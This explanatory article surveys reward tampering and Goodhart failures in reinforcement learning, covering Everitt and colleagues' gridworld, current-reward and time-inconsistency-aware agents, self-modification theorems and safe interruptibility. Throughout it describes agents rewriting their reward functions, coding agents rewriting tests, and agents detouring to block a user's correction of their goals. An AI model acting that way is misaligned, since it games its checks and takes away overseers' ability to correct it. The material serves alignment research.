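# Agent designs that remove the incentive to tamper with reward, and whether they show tampering to be a separate kind of Goodhart failure

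## Proxies, reward tampering and the question of a separate category

Reward tampering occurs when an artificial agent that maximizes a reward raises it by influencing the process that produces it, leaving the task that the reward stood for undone. Researchers have described several agent designs that remove the incentive to tamper without making the reward function any better or worse. Other ways in which reward maximization can go wrong appear to need other remedies, so one can argue that tampering is a separate kind of failure.

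### Three things called reward

Reinforcement learning trains a machine to do a task by giving it a score to maximize. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in some state and the agent picks an action. The world then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The probability of each new state depends only on the current state and the action. A standard agent chooses its actions to maximize the expected sum of its rewards.

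Chess programs have learned this way, and developers now train large language models on rewards too. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes three common sources of these rewards: a model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, the verdict of another AI system, and automatic checks such as unit tests for code.

The theory puts the source of the reward outside the world that the agent acts on, but in real systems it is part of that world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) points out that the computer storing a generalist AI agent's reward values is part of the agent's environment. This makes the word "reward" too broad. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) separates its meanings, and most of the later discussion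 uses that paper's framework.

The intended reward is the reward that would correctly express the designer's task. The implemented reward function is the program, device or person that turns information about the world into a reward. The observed reward is the number that reaches the agent, whatever produced it. For a self-driving car that has to reach an address, the intended reward is high when the car is there. The implemented reward function might be a few lines of code that compare a GPS reading with the address. Normally, the observed reward is the output of that code and matches the intended reward.

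Let R(S; Θ) be the reward for state S under a reward function with parameters Θ. The intended reward at time t is R(Sₜ; Θ*), and the observed reward is R(Sₜ; Θₜ). The subscript on Θₜ means that the implemented reward function can change from one step to the next, and the agent's own actions may help cause the change.

### Goodhart's law and its four effects

An observed reward is a proxy, a measurable quantity that somebody optimizes in place of the goal they want. Goodhart's law comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who noted in a 1975 discussion of British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. The term "Goodhart effect" is now used broadly for any way in which optimizing a proxy breaks its link with the goal.

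Scott Garrabrant argued in *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) that Goodhart's law covers several different mechanisms. He named "(at least) four" of them, leaving the list open to additions. Below, U* stands for the goal and U for the proxy. The basketball examples come from *New paper*, in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced a longer treatment of the taxonomy.

Regressional Goodhart is a statistical effect. Suppose the proxy U equals the goal U* plus noise X. Choosing the option with the highest U partly selects for high X, so its U* will on average be lower than its U. For example, height is correlated with basketball ability and even contributes to it, but a random seven-foot person in their twenties would probably lose to the best player, who is 6'3". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says this effect is unavoidable because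 every inexact measure diverges from the goal somewhere in the tail. It is also the mildest of the four Goodhart effects, since the option with the highest proxy value is usually still the best bet, though less good than its proxy value suggests.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes the proxy U to values far outside the range where anyone has observed it tracking the goal U*. For example, taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The proxy may rest on a simplified model that was accurate enough in the familiar range, or the world may follow different rules at the extreme, where even a correct model of the familiar range doesn't apply.

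U and U* move together if U* causes U or if a third thing causes both. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes to raise U by a route that bypasses U*, which leaves U* unchanged. For example, someone who notices that basketball players are tall and practises basketball to grow taller will gain no height. Manheim and Garrabrant list a variety called metric manipulation, in which someone sets the measure directly, as when a teacher changes the grades in the book. Garrabrant's test for causal Goodhart is whether the effect disappears when one samples worlds where U happens to be high instead of acting to make it high.

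Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goal, W. When the first agent optimizes the proxy U, the second has a reason to make high values of U coincide with high values of W, which breaks the link between high values of U and the true goal U*. For example, if basketball teams select players by height, aspiring professionals might lie about theirs.

These effects often occur together, and an adversary can work through any of the other three.

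### Tampering and gaming

Everitt and colleagues define reward tampering as inappropriate influence by the agent on its reward process. The process includes the implemented reward function, the sensors that inform it, and any channel through which a user can update it. An agent whose bad work prompts the user to correct the reward function has also influenced the process, but this is not tampering. For changes to the reward function, they define "inappropriate" in terms of the user's assumptions. The user assumes, perhaps implicitly, that certain conditions will hold and that under those conditions the implemented reward function will eventually match the intended one. Typically the conditions include that the agent does not alter the code or distort the feedback that trains it. An agent tampers if it influences the reward function by making one of these conditions fail.

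Somebody has to decide which part of the world counts as the reward function, and which conditions go with it, before anyone can say whether tampering has occurred. A bare Markov decision process contains only states, actions and numbers, so nobody can find tampering in it without that labelling.

Tampering takes different forms depending on which part of the process the agent reaches. In reward-function tampering, the agent changes the implemented reward function. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to rewrite the score.

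Input tampering feeds the reward function false information about the world without changing the function itself. The self-driving car could find a fault in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving. Some influence is harmless here too. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows, as the designer expected. Everitt and colleagues call it tampering when the agent pushes the relation between the relevant facts and the observation beyond its intended range.

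Feedback tampering means influencing the people or data from which a system learns its reward function. For example, an agent that receives updates from its manufacturer might work out how to forge one that gives it the maximum reward in every state. Everitt and colleagues classify this as reward-function tampering because the result is a changed reward function. Feedback tampering still deserves its own name, because an agent can do it without changing any code, just by influencing the person who gives the feedback.

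Most of these examples are hypothetical, and in 2021 Everitt and colleagues judged that agents at the time mostly lacked the ability to tamper seriously. That judgment is now out of date, since Wang and colleagues list rewriting tests as a typical pattern among AI agents that write code.

In reward gaming, by contrast, the agent gets unintended reward from a badly specified reward function without altering the reward process. The standard example is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an agent rewarded for hitting targets along the course learned to score more by going in circles and hitting the same few targets repeatedly. The scoring worked exactly as its designers had specified. DeepMind (2020) attributes such behaviour to a misspecified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm.

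"Reward hacking" usually covers both gaming and tampering. "Wireheading", an older term from experiments with electrodes in the brain, has no settled meaning. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* uses it only for direct interference with the reward signal on its way into the learning algorithm. Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Defining AI wireheading*, uses it for manipulating any narrow channel that was supposed to measure the goal.

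The border between gaming and tampering is not perfectly sharp. Everitt and colleagues describe input tampering as a special variety of gaming, in which a doctored input causes the reward function to give the wrong reward. Armstrong gives an example in which gaming and tampering are hard to separate. An AI has the task of raising air pressure, and the world's barometers measure its success. If it builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air, it has manipulated the measurement. If the domes grow until they merge into a single dome around the planet, the AI really has raised the air pressure, but no particular size of dome marks the change from manipulating the measurement to doing the task.

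### The rocks-and-diamonds gridworld

Everitt and colleagues use one small example to explain their designs. An agent moves around a grid that contains rocks, a diamond and a goal area. It pushes an object by walking into it from a neighbouring cell. The intended task is to bring diamonds, and no rocks, to the goal area, so the intended reward at each step is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks.

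The version for reward-function tampering makes the reward function part of the grid. Two special tiles hold two weights, one for rocks and one for diamonds, and the observed reward at time t is

Rₜ = (diamond weight at t) × (diamonds in goal area) + (rock weight at t) × (rocks in goal area).

Each weight is either +1 or −1, and it flips whenever the agent stands on its tile. Another tile represents the user, and when the agent walks over it, the weights are set to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The episode begins with the weights reversed, so the implemented reward function gives positive reward for rocks. The user assumes that the agent will not avoid the user tile or step on the weight tiles. If both assumptions hold, the reward function ends up correct.

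A little arithmetic shows why a standard agent breaks them.

| Contents of the goal area | Initial weights (rock +1, diamond −1) | After a visit to the user (rock −1, diamond +1) | After tampering (both +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rock | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| One diamond | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| One rock and one diamond | 0 | 0 | +2 |

The middle column of numbers is also the intended reward. When both weights are +1, every object the agent pushes into the goal area earns reward, and the agent can change the initial weights to these values by stepping once onto the diamond tile. An optimal standard agent therefore sets both weights to +1 and collects everything. It observes a reward of 2 for a rock and a diamond together, although that outcome is worth 0 to the user.

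*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, 2019) describes a different, earlier gridworld with the same name. In that version, the reward function starts out correct, and the agent changes the rules by pushing words around, as in the puzzle game Baba Is You. In the later version, the reward function starts with an error that a user can fix, so the gridworld also tests whether an agent will let itself be corrected.

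### Reading a causal influence diagram

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to find out in general when an agent has a reason to tamper. In these graphs, square nodes are the agent's decisions, circles are chance events such as states of the world, and diamonds are utilities, the quantities whose expected sum the agent maximizes. A solid arrow from one node to another means the first may causally affect the second. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

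An agent has an incentive to tamper when it can cause tampering and tampering raises what the agent is optimizing. In a causal diagram, the agent can change a variable X only if a directed path leads from one of its decisions to X, and changing X can raise a utility only if a directed path leads from X to that utility. So the agent can have an incentive to influence a variable only if the variable lies on a directed path from a decision to a utility.

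In the gridworld, the agent's first action A₁ affects the next state S₂, which affects the reward R₂. The designer wants the agent to use this path, A₁ → S₂ → R₂, because it runs through the objects in the goal area. But A₁ also affects the weights Θ₂, which affect the reward too. This second path, A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, may give the agent an incentive to tamper.

If every path from a variable to a utility runs through the agent's own later decisions, the agent can gain from influencing the variable only by making it more informative. For example, a robot might wipe its camera lens to steer better. This rule matters for agents that learn their reward from people.

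A path in the diagram shows only a possible incentive, because an arrow means that one variable may depend on another, and the actual probabilities may ignore the connection. For example, if the implemented reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state, the agent has nothing to gain from changing the weights, even though the path through Θ₂ is still in the diagram. If there is no path, the agent's influence cannot get through, whatever the probabilities and however capable the agent. A diagram can therefore prove that an incentive is absent, but not that one is present. This proof depends on the diagram being accurate, since every arrow the modeller leaves out is an assumption about the world.

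### The argument in three premises

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter proposed preventing tampering by changing the agent's incentives. They did not expect the more obvious defence, guarding the reward function by isolating or encrypting it, for instance, to hold against a sufficiently capable agent. One of their designs, the current-reward agent, scores imagined futures with the reward function it has now, so getting a more generous reward function later has no value to it in itself. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) has since applied this idea to trained agents. The design does not correct mistakes in the reward function, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that all their designs leave open the problem of specifying a good one.

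The argument that tampering is a separate category builds on this contrast:

1. A change in the agent's design removes the incentive to tamper while the reward function stays as it was.
2. No such change removes the other Goodhart effects.
3. Failures that differ in this way differ in structure.

If all three hold, tampering is structurally separate from the other Goodhart effects.

This argument is a reconstruction from positions scattered through the literature. Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar come closest to the first two premises in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* (2019), which is also the source of the notation U and U*. They observe that current solutions to tampering change the causal graph to remove the incentive, whereas solutions to badly designed proxies have the agent take the proxy less literally, for example by adding uncertainty about it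 or penalizing side effects. But they class tampering as causal Goodhart and do not draw the argument's conclusion.

Rohin Shah comes closest to the third premise in the *Alignment Newsletter* (2019). Shah doubted that anyone would find a solution to all of wireheading that didn't also solve the rest of specification gaming, because wireheading in general has no particular features for such a solution to use. Shah made an exception for reward tampering, which has "clear distinguishing features" and could have solutions of its own, but did not expect it to be a major source of risk from AI. A commenter on *Clarifying wireheading terminology* also grouped failures by their solution, and would put input tampering, reward-function tampering and wireheading together because, in the commenter's view, model-based AI solves all three.

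Recent work on language models mostly puts tampering in the same category as other Goodhart failures. Wang and colleagues define a proxy gap, the difference between the true objective and the proxy reward, and treat tampering with the evaluator as one way to exploit it, alongside flattery and long-windedness.

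## Judging futures by the present reward function

A planning agent predicts where each possible plan would lead, scores the predicted futures, and starts on the plan with the best score. A standard agent scores a future by the rewards it would receive there. If the plan includes rewriting the reward function, those rewards come from the rewritten function, so the plan can score well just because of the rewrite. A current-reward agent scores the same future with its present reward function, so the rewrite doesn't affect the score it uses to choose what to do now.

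Everitt and colleagues give the procedure as pseudo-code. In its simplest version, the agent considers every policy available to it, where a policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation. For each policy, it predicts the states that would follow, scores each one with the present reward function, and adds up the scores. It then takes the first action of the policy with the highest total. At the next step, it repeats the process with whatever reward function is in force by then.

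To judge futures by its present reward function, an agent needs to know the rewards of states it only imagines. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent gets a reward only for the state it is actually in. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter therefore give the agent "query access", which lets it feed an imagined state to the reward function and see what reward it would give. The agent can then plan even if nobody has labelled part of the world as the reward function.

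They expect most model-based algorithms, which plan with a model of the world, to be fairly easy to convert. Model-free algorithms, which learn the value of actions directly from experience, may be harder. For their gridworld, they built a model-free version by training one value function for the number of rocks in the goal area and another for the number of diamonds. The current reward function determines which of the two the agent maximizes. The standard agent collected more reward, but the current-reward agent did much better at collecting diamonds.

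### The change in the sum

Let k be the present step and m the last one. A standard agent maximizes the expected value of

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ).

A current-reward agent maximizes the expected value of

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ).

The objective changes from Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ) to Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ), where both sums run from t = k + 1 to m. It still covers future states, but scores them all with the present parameters Θₖ.

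In the causal influence diagram, the worrying path was A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, which runs through the weights. When an agent plans at step 1 with its present reward function, R₂ depends on Θ₁ instead of Θ₂. This removes the arrow from Θ₂ to R₂ and so breaks that path, but it leaves the path the designer wants, A₁ → S₂ → R₂.

The agent cannot change Θ₁, because Θ₁ comes before its action A₁. In a sense it still has a reason to change Θ₁, since it would score higher if Θ₁ gave larger rewards.

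### A worked example

Suppose the present weights are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, as the designer intends, and a switch in the grid sets both to +1. For simplicity, only the reward at the final step counts.

| Plan | Final weights (diamond, rock) | Standard agent's score | Current-reward agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver a diamond | +1, −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flip the switch, then deliver a diamond and a rock | +1, +1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
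| Flip the switch, then deliver only a diamond | +1, +1 | 1 | 1 |

The ranking of the first two plans reverses. The standard agent prefers to flip the switch and deliver both objects, by 2 to 1, while the current-reward agent prefers to deliver the diamond alone, by 1 to 0. Both agents make the same predictions. The current-reward agent can know that flipping the switch would bring it an observed reward of 2, but it doesn't use that number to choose a plan.

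The last plan scores the same as the first under the present weights, so flipping the switch does not change the agent's score. The design removes the reason to tamper without adding a penalty for it.

But the tie depends on the agent sticking to its plan. Once it has flipped the switch, it will plan with the new weights and want to fetch the rock as well. In the diagram, this is the longer path A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃, which runs through the agent's next action. A TI-considering agent (TI stands for time-inconsistency) allows for this when it plans, while a TI-ignoring agent plans as if its present reward function would govern all its later actions.

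### From the Gödel machine to observation-utility agents

Everitt and colleagues suggest that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter reward-function tampering, because he was designing a machine that could rewrite all of its own software. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a computer that runs a problem-solving program alongside a search for proofs. The machine may replace any of its code, but only after proving that, according to its current utility function, switching to the new program now is worth more than leaving the code alone and searching further. It can even replace the utility function itself, provided the new one is provably better by the standards of the old one.

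Schmidhuber says the proof for a first rewrite must cover all the later rewrites that rewrite makes possible, and that the present utility function judges those too. This is his answer to the worry that a harmless first rewrite could lead to a destructive second one.

The Gödel machine also shows that this rule determines little about what the machine will do. Its typical utility function is the expected sum of future reward inputs, and the rule protects the function but not the inputs. Schmidhuber mentions environments in which the most rewarding behavior is to repeat a single pleasure-giving action forever, as fast as possible. There, the machine may delete most of its own software, including the part that searches for proofs, and this would count as an improvement under its present utility function.

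In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey argued that reinforcement learning in the real world can only define agents whose goal is to maximize expected rewards, and that people don't have this goal. The alternative is an observation-utility maximizer, which has a utility function U that assigns a number to a whole history of actions and observations. The agent predicts the histories that its actions could lead to and applies U to each one, so it doesn't need to predict the output of a separate reward device.

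Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, find the effect of this change striking. A designer can try many strategies to stop an advanced reinforcement learner from wireheading, such as punishing manipulation of the reward signal, but the agent will work against each of them. If the designer uses an observation-utility agent instead, "the problem vanishes".

Abram Demski compares the difference to that between using a word and mentioning it. "Paris is in France" uses the word "Paris" to talk about a city, whereas "'Paris' has five letters" mentions the word itself. Suppose an agent's rewards come from a module that contains a function. The reinforcement learner maximizes "the function in the module", meaning whatever the module will output, so it can succeed by replacing the function. The observation-utility agent maximizes the particular function that is in the module now. It uses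 that function to score the future in which the function has been replaced, so it gains nothing from the replacement itself.

An agent that judges futures by its present reward function differs from a reward maximizer, though a sceptic could reply that the two are really the same. Any physical agent needs hardware to calculate its scores, so one can always describe it as two machines, one that calculates scores and one that picks actions to maximize the calculator's output. The second machine then looks like a reward maximizer with the calculator as its internal source of reward. But the scores it compares are the ones that the calculator assigns today to imagined futures. If, in one of those futures, somebody has rigged the calculator to print a million, today's calculator still evaluates the events of that future and may well give it a low score. The million would matter only if the agent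 chose between futures by what the calculator will print in them, as a reward maximizer does.

A harder case is an agent that doesn't yet know what it should want. *Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post about Dewey's paper, describes a drone that has to bring someone a sandwich. The person is either at home or at work, and the drone can check which. Say that a delivery to the right place is worth 1, a delivery to the wrong place is worth 0, and checking subtracts 0.1. The drone's present utility function gives equal weight to "deliver to the home" and "deliver to the workplace", so a delivery to either place scores 0.5. Checking first and then delivering scores 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so the drone, judging by its present function, delivers without checking.

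Dewey's value learners avoid this with a fixed rule that weights the possible utility functions according to the history so far. The drone scores each imagined history with the weights the rule would assign given that history. If it learns that the person is at work and then flies there, the delivery counts for 1, and the plan scores 0.9. The agent still judges by something it has now, namely its whole rule for learning. Everitt and colleagues recommend the same extension, in which the agent optimizes the predicted output of its current learning process.

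The forum post points out that this kind of agent can't wirehead in the traditional way, because updating the weights is an abstract step in the calculation and not a physical event. The agent gains nothing by overwriting the memory where it stores the weights. It may still gain by influencing the evidence, which is the harder wireheading problem when the evidence comes from people.

### Three kinds of self-modifying agent

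Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved theorems about the idea. In their main model, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the utility function it will have at the next step. The agent can therefore give itself any utility function at any time. This overestimates what a real agent could do, but the error is on the safe side, since an agent that leaves its goals alone even with this power should also do so with less. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ below 1 makes later steps count for less.

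Their example is an intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface by submitting moves such as "Knight F3". A bug also lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates the future.

A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. The paper proves that replacing the utility function with the constant 1 is optimal for this agent, whatever else it does in the world. This policy has a value of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. With γ = 0.9 the value is 10, and playing chess well could not increase it. In the worst case, the agent's only remaining goal is to survive and keep receiving utility, and it could be hard to stop.

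An "ignorant" agent judges the future by its current utility function and assumes its current policy will choose all its later actions. Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove that self-modification doesn't change the value this agent calculates. The agent has no reason to tamper with its goals or to avoid tampering with them, so it may damage itself by accident.

A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but it correctly predicts that any policy it installs will choose its later actions. The theorem for this agent is that if its first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimal actions under the original utility function. The chess agent would foresee that a successor with a constant utility function has no reason to win, so it would leave its utility function alone.

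The proof works by induction. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a successor policy that would do worse than its original policy after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so the successor's expected utility is strictly lower and an optimal agent won't choose it. The theorem covers only situations that actually come up, and a successor may be badly prepared for those that its own behaviour rules out.

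Bill Hibbard showed in 2012 that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. That guarantee is weak because it also holds for the ignorant agent, which may pick a different optimal policy and damage itself. The 2016 result covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent, including those that break ties arbitrarily.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues admit that the realistic agent's good performance is "nearly tautological", since they measure performance by the same utility function that the agent maximizes. Comparing the other two agents is more informative. The hedonistic agent fails because it uses the wrong utility function, and changing its predictions about its later actions would not help. The ignorant agent uses the right function but can still fail because it mispredicts its later actions.

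The model also assumes that the agent knows which of its actions modify it, but a real agent would have to learn this. A realistic agent may also protect its goal in ways the designer dislikes. For example, designers often make agents try random actions to learn more about the world. Such exploration usually lowers expected utility, so the agent may modify itself to stop exploring.

### When the incentive comes back

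These theorems assume modification independence, which means that neither the agent's beliefs about the world nor its utility function depends on which modifications it has made. Everitt and colleagues later split this into three assumptions, each corresponding to arrows missing from the diagram.

First, the reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions, so the diagram has no arrows from Θ to later states. If other people or machines can read the reward function and respond to it, the agent may gain by changing it. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that changes its reward function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate.

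In the switch example, suppose a trader inspects the weights and gives three diamonds to any agent that puts a positive weight on rocks. Flipping the switch and delivering the three diamonds now scores 3 under the present weights, compared with 1 for delivering the single diamond. Even if the agent later adds a rock, the total is 3 − 1 = 2, which is still more than 1. The agent therefore tampers with its reward function because doing so scores higher under its present one. Keeping the reward function private may be hard in practice, because developers read and test reward functions and act on what they find.

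Second, the reward function must be uninformative about the world. Once the agent knows the present state and its own action, knowing the reward functions so far must not help it predict the next state:

P(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Aₜ, Θ₁, …, Θₜ) = P(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Aₜ).

This can fail if the intended reward function influences the world as well as the implemented reward function. A user's wishes may affect both how they correct the agent and what they do next in the room where it works. The agent might then disturb the weights to see how the user reacts, because the correction could reveal something useful. This failure affects agents that expect their later selves to read the later reward function, but not TI-ignoring agents, which assume they won't.

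Third, the reward function must be state-based, meaning that the reward for a given time may depend on the state of the world at that time but not on which reward function is in force then. Otherwise, the present function can reward tampering. For example, if it adds a bonus of 3 whenever both weights are +1, the direct path from A₁ through Θ₂ to R₂ returns. Flipping the switch and delivering a diamond and a rock then scores 1 − 1 + 3 = 3, and the current-reward agent flips the switch.

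A designer could also try to discourage self-modification by penalising it in the utility function. Everitt, Filan and colleagues show that a realistic agent doesn't need such a penalty. They add that some modifications are useful, such as a rewrite that makes the agent's code faster and leaves its behaviour essentially the same, and that it may be hard to write a penalty that applies to all modifications except these.

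Everitt and colleagues accept that the three assumptions will not hold completely in many contexts. They argue that a designer who knows them can still judge, case by case, how far they fail and with what consequences.

### A badly specified reward function stays bad

Even where all three assumptions hold, the agent can still behave badly if its current reward function doesn't capture what the designers want. In CoastRunners, the existing reward function gives more reward for going in circles than for racing, so a current-reward agent would go in circles too. The 2016 theorems have the same limit, because their measure of good performance rests on the unstated assumption that the original utility function captures what the designers want.

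The design also doesn't prevent false inputs. Everitt, Filan and colleagues note that their result doesn't rule out the chess agent altering the chessboard program so that it gives high rewards in lost games. The utility function stays unchanged, but the agent maximizes it using false information.

If the reward function is wrong, removing the incentive to tamper can make the outcome worse. In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, the weights start out reversed, at +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. If there is one of each object and nobody corrects the weights, the standard agent tampers and delivers both, an outcome worth 0 to the user. A current-reward agent keeps its weights and delivers only the rock, which is worth −1 to the user. Since this agent is already following its reward function without tampering, the user can get a better result only by correcting the weights.

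## Resisting or ignoring changes to the reward function

In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, the user can correct the reversed weights only if the agent walks over the user tile. A current-reward agent scores futures with its present reward function, but whether it walks over the tile also depends on what it expects its later self to do once the weights have changed.

### Time-inconsistency

A current-reward agent plans with the reward parameters Θ₁ at step 1 and with Θ₂ at step 2. If the two differ, it may abandon a plan halfway through. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that spends several steps pushing rocks into the goal area because its reward parameters favour rocks. When the parameters change to favour diamonds, the agent pushes the rocks out again to make room. Such an agent is time-inconsistent, meaning that its later choices conflict with its earlier plan even though it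 has learned nothing new about the world.

Time-inconsistency is a side effect of the current-reward design. A standard agent doesn't have this problem, because it maximizes the same quantity, its observed reward, at every step. TI-considering agents account for time-inconsistency when they plan, unlike TI-ignoring agents.

### Why an agent might protect its goals

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on that paper, gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist changed its goal to burning books, it would destroy what it now values. That outcome is terrible by its present standards, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Omohundro says an agent best serves its present utility function by continuing to maximize it, "not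 some other utility".

The same reasoning applies to milder changes. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a chess robot resists an attempt to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

Omohundro allows three exceptions, two of which match assumptions that Everitt and colleagues make about the reward function. One is a utility function that refers to itself, for example by counting the time during which the stored utility function equals zero, and so is not state-based. Another is an agent that adds a desire for retribution to its utility function and shows this to its rivals as a deterrent, which works only if the function isn't private. The third is an agent that is short of memory and deletes parts of its utility function that it never expects to use.

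Goal preservation is now a standard example of a convergent instrumental goal, meaning one that helps with a very wide range of other goals (*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, 2025). Arguments that a goal is convergent need more premises than they may seem to. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that even if self-preservation helps an agent achieve some goal, it may not help with the agent's final goals taken together. The same caution applies to goal preservation. One premise of that argument is that the agent takes future changes to its own goals into account when it plans.

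### How a TI-considering agent gains by blocking a correction

TI-considering agents meet that premise. The relevant path in the causal influence diagram is A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃. The agent's first action affects the next reward function, which determines the next action, which affects the state after that. The agent scores this state with Θ₁, its current reward function, so it gains if its later self keeps pursuing the present goal.

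In the pseudo-code from Everitt and colleagues, the agent starts at the last step and calculates what it would do there under each possible reward function. It then moves back one step at a time, using the choices it has already calculated to predict its later behavior. When it reaches the present, it can calculate what it would lose from each change to its reward function.

If the reward function is private, uninformative and state-based, the agent's only possible reason to influence it is to preserve it. Preserving it here only means ensuring that whatever the agent later considers optimal is also optimal by its current standards. The agent would have no reason to stop someone from multiplying both weights by ten, since the same deliveries would still be best.

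The "realistic" agent in the self-modification theorems is TI-considering. It preserves its original utility function, which is an advantage only if that function is right, because the agent would preserve a wrong one too.

Protecting an error in the reward function can be a form of tampering. An agent that takes a detour around the user tile breaks one of the user's assumptions. Although the agent hasn't touched the weights, it has inappropriately influenced the reward process, because the weights would have changed without the detour.

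An agent that shields its reward function from a hacker or a hardware fault is doing what its designers would want, so not all protection is tampering. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering, user correction and accidents by the source of the change, but all three have the same path in the diagram. A TI-considering agent has a reason to resist any change that would make its later self act against its present reward function, whatever the source.

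### Planning as if nothing will change

At each step, a TI-ignoring agent chooses its action as if it would also use its current reward function to choose all its later actions. If the reward function has changed by the next step, the agent uses the new one, but it doesn't account for this when choosing the earlier action.

In the diagram of what the agent maximizes, the second action is hypothetical and chosen to suit Θ₁, so there is no arrow from Θ₂ to A₂. This removes the path A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃, and no other path leads from Θ₂ to a reward. As long as the reward function is private and state-based, the agent has no reason to change it or to prevent changes to it.

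Everitt and colleagues took the idea from work on interrupting robots. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6, or do the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, for a reward of 0. This lowers the average reward for carrying to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside and sort. The person only wanted to keep the robot dry, but the shutdowns taught it to avoid the more important job.

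Orseau and Armstrong solve this by treating an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, not as part of the task. When someone presses the button, a fixed interruption policy picks the robot's actions. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite many interruptions, the policy it learns tends towards the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. The definition allows interruptions to become almost certain to take effect in the long run, but not too early, because an agent that people stop too often cannot explore enough to learn the task.

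"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) proves that Q-learning, a common learning algorithm, is safely interruptible under standard conditions, meaning that being interrupted doesn't teach it to prevent or seek interruptions. The paper also proves that a weaker form of this property holds for a slightly modified version of an idealized agent that learns to act well in every deterministic computable environment. So great intelligence doesn't by itself make an agent resist interruption.

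Their paper deals with forced actions and assumes that the designer has written a correct reward function. Everitt and colleagues applied the idea to changes in the reward function itself, where the user may be correcting a mistake.

### Three agents in the same gridworld

The weights in the gridworld start at +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. Suppose again that there is one object of each kind, that only the final reward counts, and that the agent later delivers whichever object has the higher weight at that point. The agent has three options at the start.

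| First move | What the agent later delivers | Standard agent's score | TI-considering agent's score | TI-ignoring agent's score | Worth to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the user and the weight tiles | Rock | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Step on the diamond weight | Rock and diamond | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Walk over the user tile | Diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The standard agent, as before, steps on the diamond weight and collects everything.

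The TI-considering agent makes the same predictions but scores them with the initial weights. Visiting the user would lead it to deliver a diamond, which it now values at −1, so it avoids the user and the weight tiles and gathers rocks. Its ranking of the three options is the reverse of the user's.

The TI-ignoring agent expects to deliver the rock whatever happens to the weights, so all three options score 1. It has no reason to detour, and in this grid its route takes it over the user tile. The user corrects the weights, and from the next step the agent plans with the new ones and gathers diamonds. It gets the right result partly because of where the user is standing, since nothing in its objective would make it seek out a user in a far corner.

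### Why Q-learning and Sarsa differ

These agents plan with a model of the world, but many trained agents learn the value of actions by trial and error. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies what such agents learn when a supervisor, for instance, sometimes overrides the action they choose.

Q-learning and Sarsa both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move this estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of what comes next:

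- Q-learning moves it towards R + γ max Q(S′, a′), where the maximum is over all possible next actions a′.
- Sarsa, in its usual form, moves it towards R + γ Q(S′, A′), where A′ is the next action that actually happens.

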